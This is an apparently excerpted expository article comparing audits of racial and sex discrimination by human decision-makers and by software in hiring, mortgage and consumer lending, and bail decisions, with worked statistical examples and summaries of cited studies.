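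The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave the two applicants the same answer in most pairs, and those pairs say nothing about bias. In 953 pairs it said yes only to the white name, and in 443 only to the Black name. The difference is 510 pairs, and 510 / 24,024 is 2.12%, so white names had an advantage of 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether disagreements fall more to one side than luck would explain:

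χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

If the model were equally likely to disagree in either direction, this figure would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The test treats all the pairs as independent, although each advertisement is shared by four pairs. Gao and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole advertisements and got a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

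None of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards favoured white names to a statistically significant degree. Nine favoured Black names, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested, and four showed no clear gap. Results by sex followed a similar pattern, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men and most later models favouring women. Gao and colleagues think that developers' efforts to correct bias in newer models first overshot and then came closer to neutral. This fits the results for OpenAI's models, but only one model tested dates from 2023, so the claim that a whole generation favoured white applicants is based on one model.

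A selection of the results, with the last column calculated from the counts, shows something that the averages hide:

| Model | Share of "yes" answers | Yes to white name only | Yes to Black name only | Gap in points (plus favours white) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 3.8% |
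| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |

GPT-oss-120b had almost no racial gap, yet it gave different answers to otherwise identical applicants in more than one pair in nine. These differences favored each race about equally often, so they cancelled out in the average. Some may be noise, since a language model can answer the same question differently when asked again, and others may be reactions to a particular name rather than to race. Either way, a rejected applicant would have a fair complaint, because her qualifications didn't decide the outcome. An audit that reported only the average would miss these cases. Kline and colleagues couldn't have checked employers for this, because their paired applicants differed in more than their names.

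### Is a two-point gap the same in both studies?

Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the human one, which they put at 1.6 points within the same employer and occupation. The main estimate in Kline and colleagues' article is 2.1 points, and nothing in the article matches Gao and colleagues' description of the 1.6 figure. The number 1.6 appears there with other meanings, including one estimate of how much the gap varies between firms and a baseline term in a table on how race interacts with other traits. Gao and colleagues may have used one of these by mistake. With the correct figure, the software's gap and the employers' gap are practically equal.

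The match is less meaningful than it looks because employers contacted a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91%. The model rejected about 10% of Black names and 8% of white ones, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by roughly a quarter. Among the employers, it raised the risk of hearing nothing by about 3%. The employers look worse than the model on acceptances. An employer choosing between a recruiter and a program could use the same data to make either look fairer, by choosing whether to compare rejections or acceptances.

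The four-fifths rule, the usual legal test, would not flag the employers or GPT-3.5-turbo for racial bias. The impact ratio for Black names is about 0.92 for the employers and 0.98 for GPT-3.5-turbo, well above the threshold of 0.8. All 14 models would pass on race. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, would fail on sex, because it favoured women by 5.8 percentage points while accepting only a quarter of applicants, which puts the ratio for men at about 0.79. The rule was meant for real applicants, whose qualifications vary. When applications are identical except for the name, a much smaller gap is evidence that the name affected the decision.

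The larger problem with the comparison is that the two studies tested different things. Kline and colleagues tested what each company did with an application, including the effects of its software, staff and carelessness. Gao and colleagues tested bare models with a single prompt, and switched off the step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Hardly any employer could use a screener that approves 91% of applicants. A commercial product might rank applicants against each other, follow the employer's own criteria, or hide applicants' names.

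### How much the wording matters

Audits from the second half of 2026 suggest that the bias a test finds in a model can depend on the prompt. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate a salary for twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. The versions covered every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by between 1% and 2.8%, whether it was told to act as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert.

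One of the five was GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women for interviews by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' test. When Keita and colleagues had it act as a recruiter, it put the men's salaries $899 higher on average. The two results are compatible, since an employer can also interview more women and pay them less. But an auditor who tested only interviews and one who tested only salaries would report opposite biases in the same model.

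Keita and colleagues varied the descriptions as well as the names and pronouns, using words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. To separate the two effects, they gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns then raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Stereotypically male descriptions raised it every time. Hiding names would therefore not be enough to close the gap.

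The job advertisement can also change the result. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models score how well jobs suited candidates who differed only in stated sex or race. Women's scores were lower when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "dominant" than when it used words such as "supportive". The job titles also changed, for example from sales strategist to patient care coordinator, so the wording was not the only difference. In the race comparison the titles stayed the same, and non-white candidates scored much lower when the advertisement mentioned "seamless cultural fit" than when it promised equal opportunity. Some of the equal-opportunity advertisements explicitly welcomed under-represented candidates, though, and the models may partly have been responding to that. The researchers also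 told the models each candidate's race or sex outright and traced most of the effect to that label, which a real résumé would seldom include.

Gaps between groups may be larger when a prompt includes realistic detail. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points, four times the largest racial gap in Gao and colleagues' panel.

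Some audits instead find bias that isn't there. Many audits ask a model to choose between two résumés. In 41,717 such comparisons, *Beyond the Name* (2026) traced an apparent selection-rate ratio of 0.39 to the format of the question and the order of the résumés. In real hiring, a ratio below 0.8 is generally treated as evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites another audit, by Vohra and Ravikiran, in which order and tied scores had effects as large as the demographic effects it was trying to measure.

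Researchers can correct for order by presenting each pair of applicants both ways round, which is easy with software. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten models to choose applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, putting each choice to a model twenty times, ten in each order. They compared each model before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. After post-training, the models were 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants. Gao and colleagues could not have seen this, because an audit can detect only the biases it tests for, and both applicants in each of their pairs were the same age.

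The developer of the Olmo models has published versions saved partway through post-training. Bone and colleagues tested these versions and traced the increase in age bias to one step, in which the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. The same step did the most to improve the model's judgement of skills and experience, so a developer couldn't simply remove it. Even with 83,000 applications, Kline and colleagues could only guess why their 23 firms discriminated. Software's greatest advantage in these audits was that a bias could be traced to its cause, but this depended on the developer saving and releasing the earlier versions.

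### Products that employers use

Outsiders usually need the vendor's help to audit a tool already in use. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) used records of recommendations to 156 employers from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores applicants on how they play a set of games. Swapping names would reveal little about such a tool. About 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants had applied for at least one of those positions. These figures describe what happened to real people, which no test of a model alone can do, but they can't be compared with the 2.1-point gap because real applicants differ in more than their names. An employer could also argue that the games measure something the job requires.

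Bone and colleagues counted the applicants whom all ten of their language models rejected, to estimate how often such models might shut the same person out of every employer. The share rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% afterwards. The models had also become better at recognising strong candidates, and much of the increase probably reflects agreement about weak ones. But the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% between demographic groups, mainly because of age. Still, shared software makes unfair screening easier to detect, because a regulator who tests one popular product learns about many employers at once.

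Vendors can test their own products far more often than outsiders can. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, designed an automated audit because companies retrain screening software too often for researchers to write new résumés by hand each time. They tried it on 100 invented candidates, adding signals of traits such as sex, age and disability to the résumés and ranking them with a matching program typical of the industry. Changes in candidates' scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within tolerance. Two measures of the ranking gave borderline results, one of them for the neutral résumés with no added signal. Yashwant and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough. A company that published only one could pick the measure on which it looked best.

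A hiring product may not share the faults of a general model. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared several general language models with a model built for hiring, and found significant demographic biases in the general ones. Even a good product handles only one stage of recruitment, so *Applied and Filtered* (2026) traced candidates through several stages at a public employment agency. Correspondence studies of employers have mostly lacked this kind of evidence.

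### Recruiters and software on the same applicants

A fair comparison would give recruiters and the software that might replace them the same applications, with the same names swapped. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) tested a language model by varying candidates' attributes and measuring the weight it gave to each. On average, the model discriminated very little against minorities, but it gave the same sign of competence more weight for some groups than for others. They also explain how to run a comparable experiment with recruiters, which would show whether people do the same.

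*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examined a real recruitment platform where recruiters could search a database of CVs themselves, let software match candidates to jobs, or combine the two. Recruiters searching by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than the software's, and the lists were fairer the more people deliberated. This is evidence against assuming that software is less biased, but it covers only one platform and one trait. A particular woman also can't tell from a fairer list whether her sex affected her place on it.

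In *Better Together* (2025), 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an interview with an AI system. Recruiters saw the interview reports for only one group of applicants, chosen at random, and the hiring managers who held the next interview didn't know which group a candidate came from. This design isolates what the reports add to a recruiter's judgement, but it can't measure how the software would do alone, because a recruiter drew up the shortlist in both groups.

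Recruiters who work from software's recommendations may add little judgement of their own. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment by Wilson and co-authors in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI whose recommendations favoured some races over others. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time. A correspondence study of a company that worked this way would detect the software's bias in the replies, but the people who signed the rejections might sincerely give other reasons for them.

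## Credit: is lending discrimination easier to find when a model decides?

Researchers cannot audit lending the way they audit hiring, because lying on a mortgage application is a federal crime in the United States. They can pose as borrowers to ask about a loan, but not to apply for one. To learn whom lenders approve, and at what price, they have to study real applicants, who differ in income, debts and many other ways besides race.

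### Testers at the loan desk

In 2000, pairs of testers, one white and one Black or Hispanic, visited mortgage lenders and asked how expensive a house they could afford. The two testers in each pair had nearly identical finances, but the minority tester was always slightly better qualified. Ross, Turner and colleagues (2005), in *Mortgage Lending in Chicago and Los Angeles*, analysed about 250 of these visits. In Chicago, lenders gave Black and Hispanic testers less information and help than their white partners. In Los Angeles, lenders treated minority testers worse on some measures, but the overall pattern did not differ significantly from equal treatment.

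Two visits to the same branch can differ by luck, for instance if one loan officer is in a hurry. Ross and colleagues therefore took the share of tests in which the white tester did better and subtracted the share in which the minority tester did better. If those shares were 45% and 30%, the net figure would be 15 percentage points. This works if every case that favours the minority tester is due to luck. If some officers deliberately favour minority customers, the net figure understates how often others discriminate against them.

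The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, ran a similar test in 2023 with the Justice Department. It sent 50 pairs of testers, one Black and one white, to bank branches to pose as small business owners. Bankers expressed interest in an application from 40% of the white testers but only 23% of the Black ones, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases Study on Differential Treatment of Black and White Small Business* (2024). Bankers were also more likely to suggest products the testers hadn't asked for, such as business credit cards, when the tester was Black. CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024) warns against drawing conclusions about any particular bank. The 50 pairs covered 23 institutions, about two pairs each, whereas Kline and colleagues needed about 1,000 applications per employer to single out the worst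 firms.

### The Boston study and its missing variables

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act has required lenders since 1990 to report each applicant's race, sex and income, and whether the loan was approved. The first year's figures showed that Boston lenders had rejected about 30% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 11% of white ones. Lenders replied that the figures left out applicants' credit histories and debts, and the size of the loan relative to the home's value.

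The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked the area's 131 most active mortgage lenders for 38 more facts about each applicant. It ended up with more than 700 Black and Hispanic applicants and 2,300 white ones. Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, then fitted a logistic regression, which has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + c × minority

Here p is the probability that the lender refuses the loan, the x's are facts such as debt and past missed payments, and "minority" is 1 for Black and Hispanic applicants and 0 for white ones. If c is above zero, minority applicants were more likely to be refused than white applicants with the same recorded finances. The extra facts explained much of the gap, cutting the ratio of minority to white denial rates from 2.7 to about 1.6. Lenders refused 11% of white applicants and, by the model's estimate, would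 have refused 17% of minority applicants with the same characteristics. The Wilson Quarterly's *Race and Real Estate* gives the adjusted rates from the study's 1996 version as 28% for minority applicants and 20% for white ones.

The estimate of c would be too high if lenders also considered something that wasn't among the x's and minority applicants did worse on it. Critics suggested several such factors, including co-signers, gifts towards the down payment and cash available at closing. Browne and Tootell, two of the study's researchers, answered in 1995 that most of these were already in the data, directly or through a close substitute, and that including them didn't remove the effect of race. Other critics argued that every borrower is unique, but Browne and Tootell pointed out that nobody had explained why the quirks of minority applicants should be less favourable than those of similar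 white applicants. Some critics, as Tootell had noted in 1993, took the effect of race itself as proof that a variable was missing, an argument that no amount of data could answer.

A more technical objection was that applicants negotiate. Someone who hears that the bank is about to refuse her may offer a larger down payment, so the bank's decision partly determines the loan size that is supposed to explain it. Browne and Tootell doubted that this happened often, because recent home buyers nationwide had a median of only $1,036 in liquid assets in 1990. They also replaced the recorded loan-to-value ratio with one predicted from other facts, and race remained statistically significant.

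The most persistent objection was that if lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority borrowers they approved would default less often than white borrowers, and there was no sign that they did. Browne and Tootell used invented figures to show how this test can fail. Suppose a lender approves white applicants whose chance of default is up to 5%, but minority applicants only up to 4%. If the two groups are equally creditworthy, 2.3% of approved white borrowers and 1.8% of approved minority borrowers default, so the test detects the discrimination. But if fewer minority applicants are very safe and more are in the 2–4% range, the minority default rate becomes 2.4%. The lender would then appear to favor minority applicants, even though it still holds them to the stricter cutoff.

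*What We Know About Mortgage Lending Discrimination in America*, a review by the federal housing department, concluded that neither differences in creditworthiness nor statistical problems explained away the Boston result. Ross and colleagues cite studies by a federal banking regulator that modelled lenders one at a time and found less evidence of discrimination. The Boston study may be right about Boston in 1990, but its method can't prove that its list of variables is complete.

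Munnell and colleagues also explained why bank examiners had missed the pattern. Fewer than one in five applicants had no blemish, and lenders approved about 97% of the minority applicants who had none. Loan officers had discretion over the rest, and seemed readier to overlook the flaws of white applicants. An examiner who opened almost any rejected file would find a plausible reason for the rejection. The bias was visible only across many files, and most banks had too few minority applicants for a statistical test.

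Software has since helped researchers account for the missing variables, even where people make the final decision. US mortgage lenders usually run applications through automated underwriting systems, which recommend whether to approve them without considering race. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) uses those recommendations to check lenders' decisions. Recorded risk factors explained most of the gap in denials between groups, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points. If a race-blind program approves fewer minority applicants than the recorded factors predict, it must be responding to something else that differs between the groups. The researchers used this to estimate the effect of factors missing from their data, which accounted for some of the remaining gap. According to the Philadelphia Fed's summary of the paper, unequal treatment has recently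 played a smaller role than earlier research suggested. The finding doesn't show whether the program's own criteria are fair.

If a model makes the whole decision and an investigator can see its inputs, the investigator no longer has to argue about what the lender considered, only about whether the lender should have considered it.

### When the lender has no record of race

Mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, a federal rule called Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about it, so an investigator who wants to compare approval rates by race must guess each applicant's race, usually from surname and address.

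The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with census figures on how many people with a given surname belong to each group. It then adjusts for where the applicant lives:

P(Black | surname, area) = P(Black | surname) × P(area | Black) / Σ [P(group | surname) × P(area | group)]

The sum runs over all groups. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and her neighbourhood is home to one in 1,000 of the country's Black residents and one in 4,000 of its white residents. The probability that she is Black is then (0.5 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.00025), or 80%.

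Many individual guesses are wrong. In 2014 Charles River Associates, a consultancy working for a lenders' trade association, tested the method on mortgage applicants whose race was on record. When the consultancy counted applicants as Black only if the method gave them at least an 80% probability of being Black, it identified just 24% of the Black applicants.

Random errors in labelling applicants' race make a gap look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white and 45% of Black applicants, but a fifth of those whom the investigator labels Black are white, and 5% of those labelled white are Black. The labelled groups will have approval rates of about 59% for white and 48% for Black applicants, so the 15-point gap will look like 11 points. Real errors are not random, though, because the method tends to miss Black people who live in mostly white neighbourhoods. If the people it misses are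 also richer, the Black applicants it does identify will be poorer than Black applicants in general, and the gap may look too large.

This affects audits of both loan officers and models, but not necessarily to the same degree. An officer who meets applicants reacts to the race he sees, including that of Black applicants the method fails to identify. A model that uses addresses relies on some of the same information as the method, which can make the gap look larger than it is. Paired testing avoids the problem because the researchers know each tester's race.

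### Online lenders and learned models

Researchers have to separate a surcharge for race from one for risk. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) does this with loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee. These two government-sponsored companies bear the loss if the borrower defaults, and charge the lender a fee based on a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. The lender therefore pays the same for default risk on any two borrowers in the same cell of the grid, so default risk can't explain a higher price for Black and Latino borrowers in that cell.

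They did pay more, both on these loans and on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Bartlett and colleagues estimate the total cost at over $450 million a year. On the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, online lenders had about the same gap as traditional ones. On FHA loans, online lenders had a smaller gap in 2009–2015 and, for refinancing, in 2018–2019. An earlier version of the study had results more favorable to algorithmic lenders. NBER's digest of that version, *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, reports a larger price gap at face-to-face lenders and no gap in rejections at algorithmic ones. In slides from 2019, Bartlett and colleagues put the surcharge at 7.92 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for home purchases and 3.56 for refinancing.

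Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, known as discount points, to lower their interest rate, so the rate is only part of a loan's price. In a 2021 study of FHA loans, Bhutta and Hizmo found that differences in these fees offset the higher rates minority borrowers paid. An investigator who looked only at interest rates would have reported that minority borrowers were overcharged.

More accurate models can also widen gaps between groups. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares predictions of default on US mortgages from 2009 to 2013 made with a traditional logistic regression and with machine-learning methods. A better model's predictions vary more, because it finds differences among borrowers whom the older model treated as alike. Suppose the old model gives each of 100 white and 100 Black borrowers a 10% chance of default. The new model assigns 6% to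 60 of the white borrowers and 16% to the other 40. It assigns 4% to 40 of the Black borrowers and 14% to the other 60. Each group's average is still 10%, but 60 white borrowers now look safer than before, compared with only 40 Black borrowers.

In the real data, Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than other borrowers to gain in this way. When they simulated a credit market, approvals would probably have risen for every group, but average prices could have risen for Black and Hispanic borrowers, as FinRegLab's summary notes. Fuster and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the new model's greater flexibility in relating its inputs to default, rather than to its inferring race from them. Deleting inputs that hint at race would therefore not have prevented most of the change.

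Both studies concern systems that lenders could have used in the 2010s. Donald Bowen and three co-authors have since tested large language models as mortgage underwriters, using real application data in which they varied race and credit score. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* reports that the models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) reports that Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher for the same approval rate. Telling the model to use no bias almost eliminated the approval gap. Such instructions may be unreliable, since they stopped working in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment once the prompt included realistic detail. The mortgage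 test used general models, not a product that a lender had adopted.

### What three investigations of lenders' models found

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him twenty times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar differences. New York's Department of Financial Services demanded records from Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and analysed its decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. In 2021 the department reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results, and the bank could identify the factors behind the decisions people had complained about. Many couples had wrongly assumed that sharing finances meant sharing a credit history. The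 department criticised the bank for poor customer service and for not explaining its decisions well.

No complainant could have established any of this by comparing two credit limits. But comparing people with similar credit histories does not show whether those histories are fair. A woman may have little credit history because the household's accounts have always been in her husband's name, and the analysis would treat that as a legitimate difference.

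In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested Upstart, a company whose model evaluates borrowers for banks. The group requested loan quotes for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid almost $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax act as an independent monitor, using data and information about the model that Upstart supplied.

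The monitor published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It did not find that the model's inputs were close substitutes for race, but it found a substantial gap in approvals for Black applicants and identified an alternative model with a smaller gap. Upstart objected to the loss of accuracy, and the two sides never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up. The monitor had better access than the outside testers and diagnosed the problem much more clearly, but it could not make Upstart change its model.

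Massachusetts's attorney general could legally compel answers. In July 2025 her office announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The office alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate of borrowers from each applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that a separate rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. It also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary decisions by its staff. Because the case settled, no court tested these claims, and outsiders cannot recalculate the disparity from the settlement. The first two alleged faults were an input and a written rule, so an investigator could identify them without understanding how the model combined everything else.

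### The search for a less discriminatory model

The disagreement at Upstart was over what lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative. Even a practice that serves a legitimate business need fails the traditional disparate impact test if a less harmful practice would serve that need about as well. (The CFPB removed this test from Regulation B in 2026, though NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that it still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act.)

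With a model, the lender can look for alternatives systematically. It trains hundreds of versions, dropping some inputs, changing the settings or penalising gaps between groups during training. It then measures each version's accuracy and its impact ratio, usually with inferred race. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that the model rates a random borrower who defaulted as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. A guess would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. With invented figures, the results might include these:

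| Version | AUC | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the lender's first choice) | 0.760 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| B | 0.757 | 60% | 48% | 0.80 |
| C | 0.735 | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |

The lender can retrain version A on different random samples of its past loans to see how much the AUC varies by chance. If the AUC varies by 0.005 either way, version B is not measurably worse, and the lender would struggle to justify keeping A. Version C is clearly less accurate. The lender can estimate what C's extra defaults would cost, but it cannot calculate how much it ought to pay for a smaller gap.

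The accuracy figures are also less certain than they look. Version B would approve some applicants whom the lender used to reject, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid (the selective labels problem). The lender could find out by lending to a random sample of them. A lender that tries hundreds of versions will also find a few that look good by chance, so it has to check the version it picks on loans it didn't use in the search.

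A bank can do something similar with the written rules its loan officers follow. It could raise the maximum ratio of debt to income from 36% to 40%, run old applications through the new rule and count how many would have qualified. But in Boston, more than half of the applications exceeded one of the standard benchmarks, so decisions often depended on which exceptions officers were willing to make. The bank can't tell from old files how the same officers would have used their discretion under different guidance. It could train half its officers differently and compare the two groups' decisions a year later, but that would test only one alternative in the time software needs to test thousands. Browne and Tootell thought that subtle differences in judgement might be harder to correct than an openly discriminatory policy, and that lenders might have to change how they train, hire and promote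 staff as well as monitor themselves.

### Reasons for refusal

US lenders must also explain individual refusals. Under Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards, and the reasons it gives must be ones it actually used. NCLC lists the duty to explain refusals among the parts of Regulation B that the 2026 changes left alone.

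A points-based risk score can meet the requirement almost exactly. Suppose applicants who barely pass score an average of 55 points for payment history, 50 for level of debt and 20 for length of credit history, and a rejected applicant scored 45, 25 and 19. She fell short by 25 points on debt, 10 on payment history and 1 on length of history, so the notice should list debt first and payment history second.

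In a complex learned model, the effect of each input may depend on all the others. High debt might count heavily against someone with a short credit history and hardly at all against someone with a long one. The lender then needs a post-hoc explanation, and two reasonable methods can give different principal reasons. The lender can at least check the reasons in the notice by changing an input and rescoring the application. If lowering the debt barely changes the score, debt was probably not the main reason.

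Nobody can check a loan officer's reasons this way, and the Boston data suggest that they need checking. After deciding on each application, lenders reported on a questionnaire whether the applicant's credit history had met their guidelines. They recorded some rejected applicants with virtually no credit problems as failing. Browne and Tootell found that the answers depended on factors unrelated to credit history, such as the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and were very strongly correlated with race. They concluded that the lenders were largely reporting the decision itself. An applicant given such an answer as the reason for her refusal could spend a year trying to repair a credit history that had little wrong with it.

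## Bail: what can be learned about judges, and about the risk scores they are given?

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision is supposed to depend only on what the defendant would do if released, not on guilt or punishment. In most US states, the judge must predict whether he will miss a court date or commit another crime (either counts as pretrial misconduct), though New York tells judges to consider only missed court dates. If the judge releases him, her prediction can be checked against what he does, but if she jails him, nobody can find out whether it was right.

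Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and jails the other 30. Of those released, 14 miss court or get arrested again. Her record doesn't show how many of the 30 would have done the same, so it would look identical whether she was right to jail all of them or none. This is the selective labels problem again. Releasing defendants at random would solve it, but a court is unlikely to do that.

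The judge also sees things that researchers don't have on file, such as the defendant's manner and clothes. If she jails Black defendants more often than white defendants with the same charge and record, she may be reacting to race, or to something in the courtroom that predicts a missed hearing. Critics of the Boston mortgage study raised the same objection about missing variables. A correspondence study could settle which explanation is right, but researchers can't bring matched pairs of fictitious defendants before a judge.

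### Comparing defendants of equal risk

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, avoided both problems by using the way New York City assigns its judges. They studied 595,186 cases that 268 judges heard between 2008 and 2013. White defendants went free before trial in 76.7% of cases and Black defendants in 69.5%, counting anyone who couldn't pay bail as jailed. Among cases from the same court and shift, the gap was 6.8 percentage points. They wanted to know how much of that gap would remain between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released.

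Judges in New York rotate through the courtrooms, and defendants usually appear shortly after arrest before whichever judge is on duty. Judges on the same kind of shift therefore see similar defendants, so if one releases many more than another, the difference comes from the judge.

The next step is to estimate what share of all defendants, including the jailed ones, would have misbehaved if released. If a judge released everyone, we could measure this share directly from her cases, because there would be no selective labels. No judge does, but some come close. Suppose the share of released Black defendants who misbehave is 34% for judges who release 70% of defendants, 37% for those who release 80%, and 40% for those who release 90%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 43%. Using real data, Arnold and colleagues estimated that 34.6% of all white defendants and 43.6%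 of all Black defendants would have misbehaved.

The rest is arithmetic. This table uses the study's citywide averages, scaled to 1,000 defendants of each race:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 767 | 695 |
| Released, then misbehaved | 204 | 231 |
| Released, then behaved | 563 | 464 |
| Would misbehave if everyone were released | 346 | 436 |
| Would behave if everyone were released | 654 | 564 |
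| Release rate among those who would behave | 563 / 654 = 86% | 464 / 564 = 82% |
| Release rate among those who would misbehave | 204 / 346 = 59% | 231 / 436 = 53% |

White defendants are released more often than Black defendants, by about 4 percentage points among people who would behave if released and 6 points among people who would not. The average, weighted by how common each kind of defendant is, is 4.7 points. After adjusting for court and shift, Arnold and colleagues estimate 4.2 points, or 62% of the 6.8-point gap in release rates. They attribute the other 38% to differences in risk. Two other ways of extending the line give a discriminatory share of 79%. By the lower estimate, 87% of the judges favoured white defendants, and closing the gap would mean releasing about 2,600 more Black defendants a year.

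The researchers don't need a complete list of the facts the judge considered. If a defendant's manner helped her predict his behaviour, that would show up in how the people she released behaved. The researchers also avoid controlling for too much. If police arrest Black people more readily, comparing defendants with the same arrest record hides some of the harm that judges do by relying on that record. Controlling for such facts shrank the estimate from 4.2 points to 3.5.

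The assignment of judges may not be quite random, although the researchers' tests did not reject it, and the line might bend beyond the most lenient judges. But for the estimated discrimination to disappear, the misconduct rate among Black defendants would have to be 51.6%, 17 points above the white rate and close to the highest rate consistent with the data. Even without extending any line, the behaviour of people released by judges with a 90% release rate limits the estimate of discrimination to between 4 and 7 points.

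Equal risk is harder to define. The main analysis treats a new arrest as misconduct, but arrests depend on the police as well as the defendant. If officers watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, the method counts the extra arrests as higher risk, and some of the 38% may be discrimination by the police rather than the judge. The analysis also counts new arrests that New York's judges were not supposed to consider, though the result held under other definitions of misconduct.

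The 62% measures disparate impact, so it doesn't show that any judge meant to treat Black defendants worse. Using a further model, Arnold and colleagues found both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a judge relies on real differences between groups to assess people she knows little about. They could not tell which of the two kept a particular defendant in jail.

A judge's estimated gap in earlier cases predicted her gap in later ones well, so a court could in principle identify the judges who most needed attention. The study detected discrimination by nearly nine in ten judges, but its data identified them only by anonymous codes, so the public did not learn their names. Judges are also largely immune from lawsuits over their rulings.

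### The same test on an algorithm

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) applied the method to software in a companion paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. They trained a model on released defendants in New York to predict misconduct from the charge and criminal history, leaving out race, ethnicity and sex. They then had it recommend releasing 73% of defendants, the same share that the judges released. Among defendants with equal potential for misconduct, the model's release rate was 7.9 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used risk tool, had a gap of 6.7 percentage points.

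Both gaps are larger than the judges' 4.2 points, on the same measure and in the same city. No court used these models, and a developer trying to reduce the gap might have done better. Still, the result contradicts the idea that excluding race from software's inputs is enough to make it fair.

The researchers also found the model easier to audit than the judges. When they ignored selective labels and looked only at released defendants, the model's estimated gap was just 1.2 points too small. They could also repair the model. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) traced the discrimination to inputs that differed systematically between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. By measuring and removing those differences, they built algorithms that no longer discriminated by this measure and that predicted misconduct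 more accurately. For judges, the 2022 study could only simulate a remedy, race-specific release quotas for the most discriminatory ones. The quotas would have cut the average disparity by 36%, but US courts would probably not accept them.

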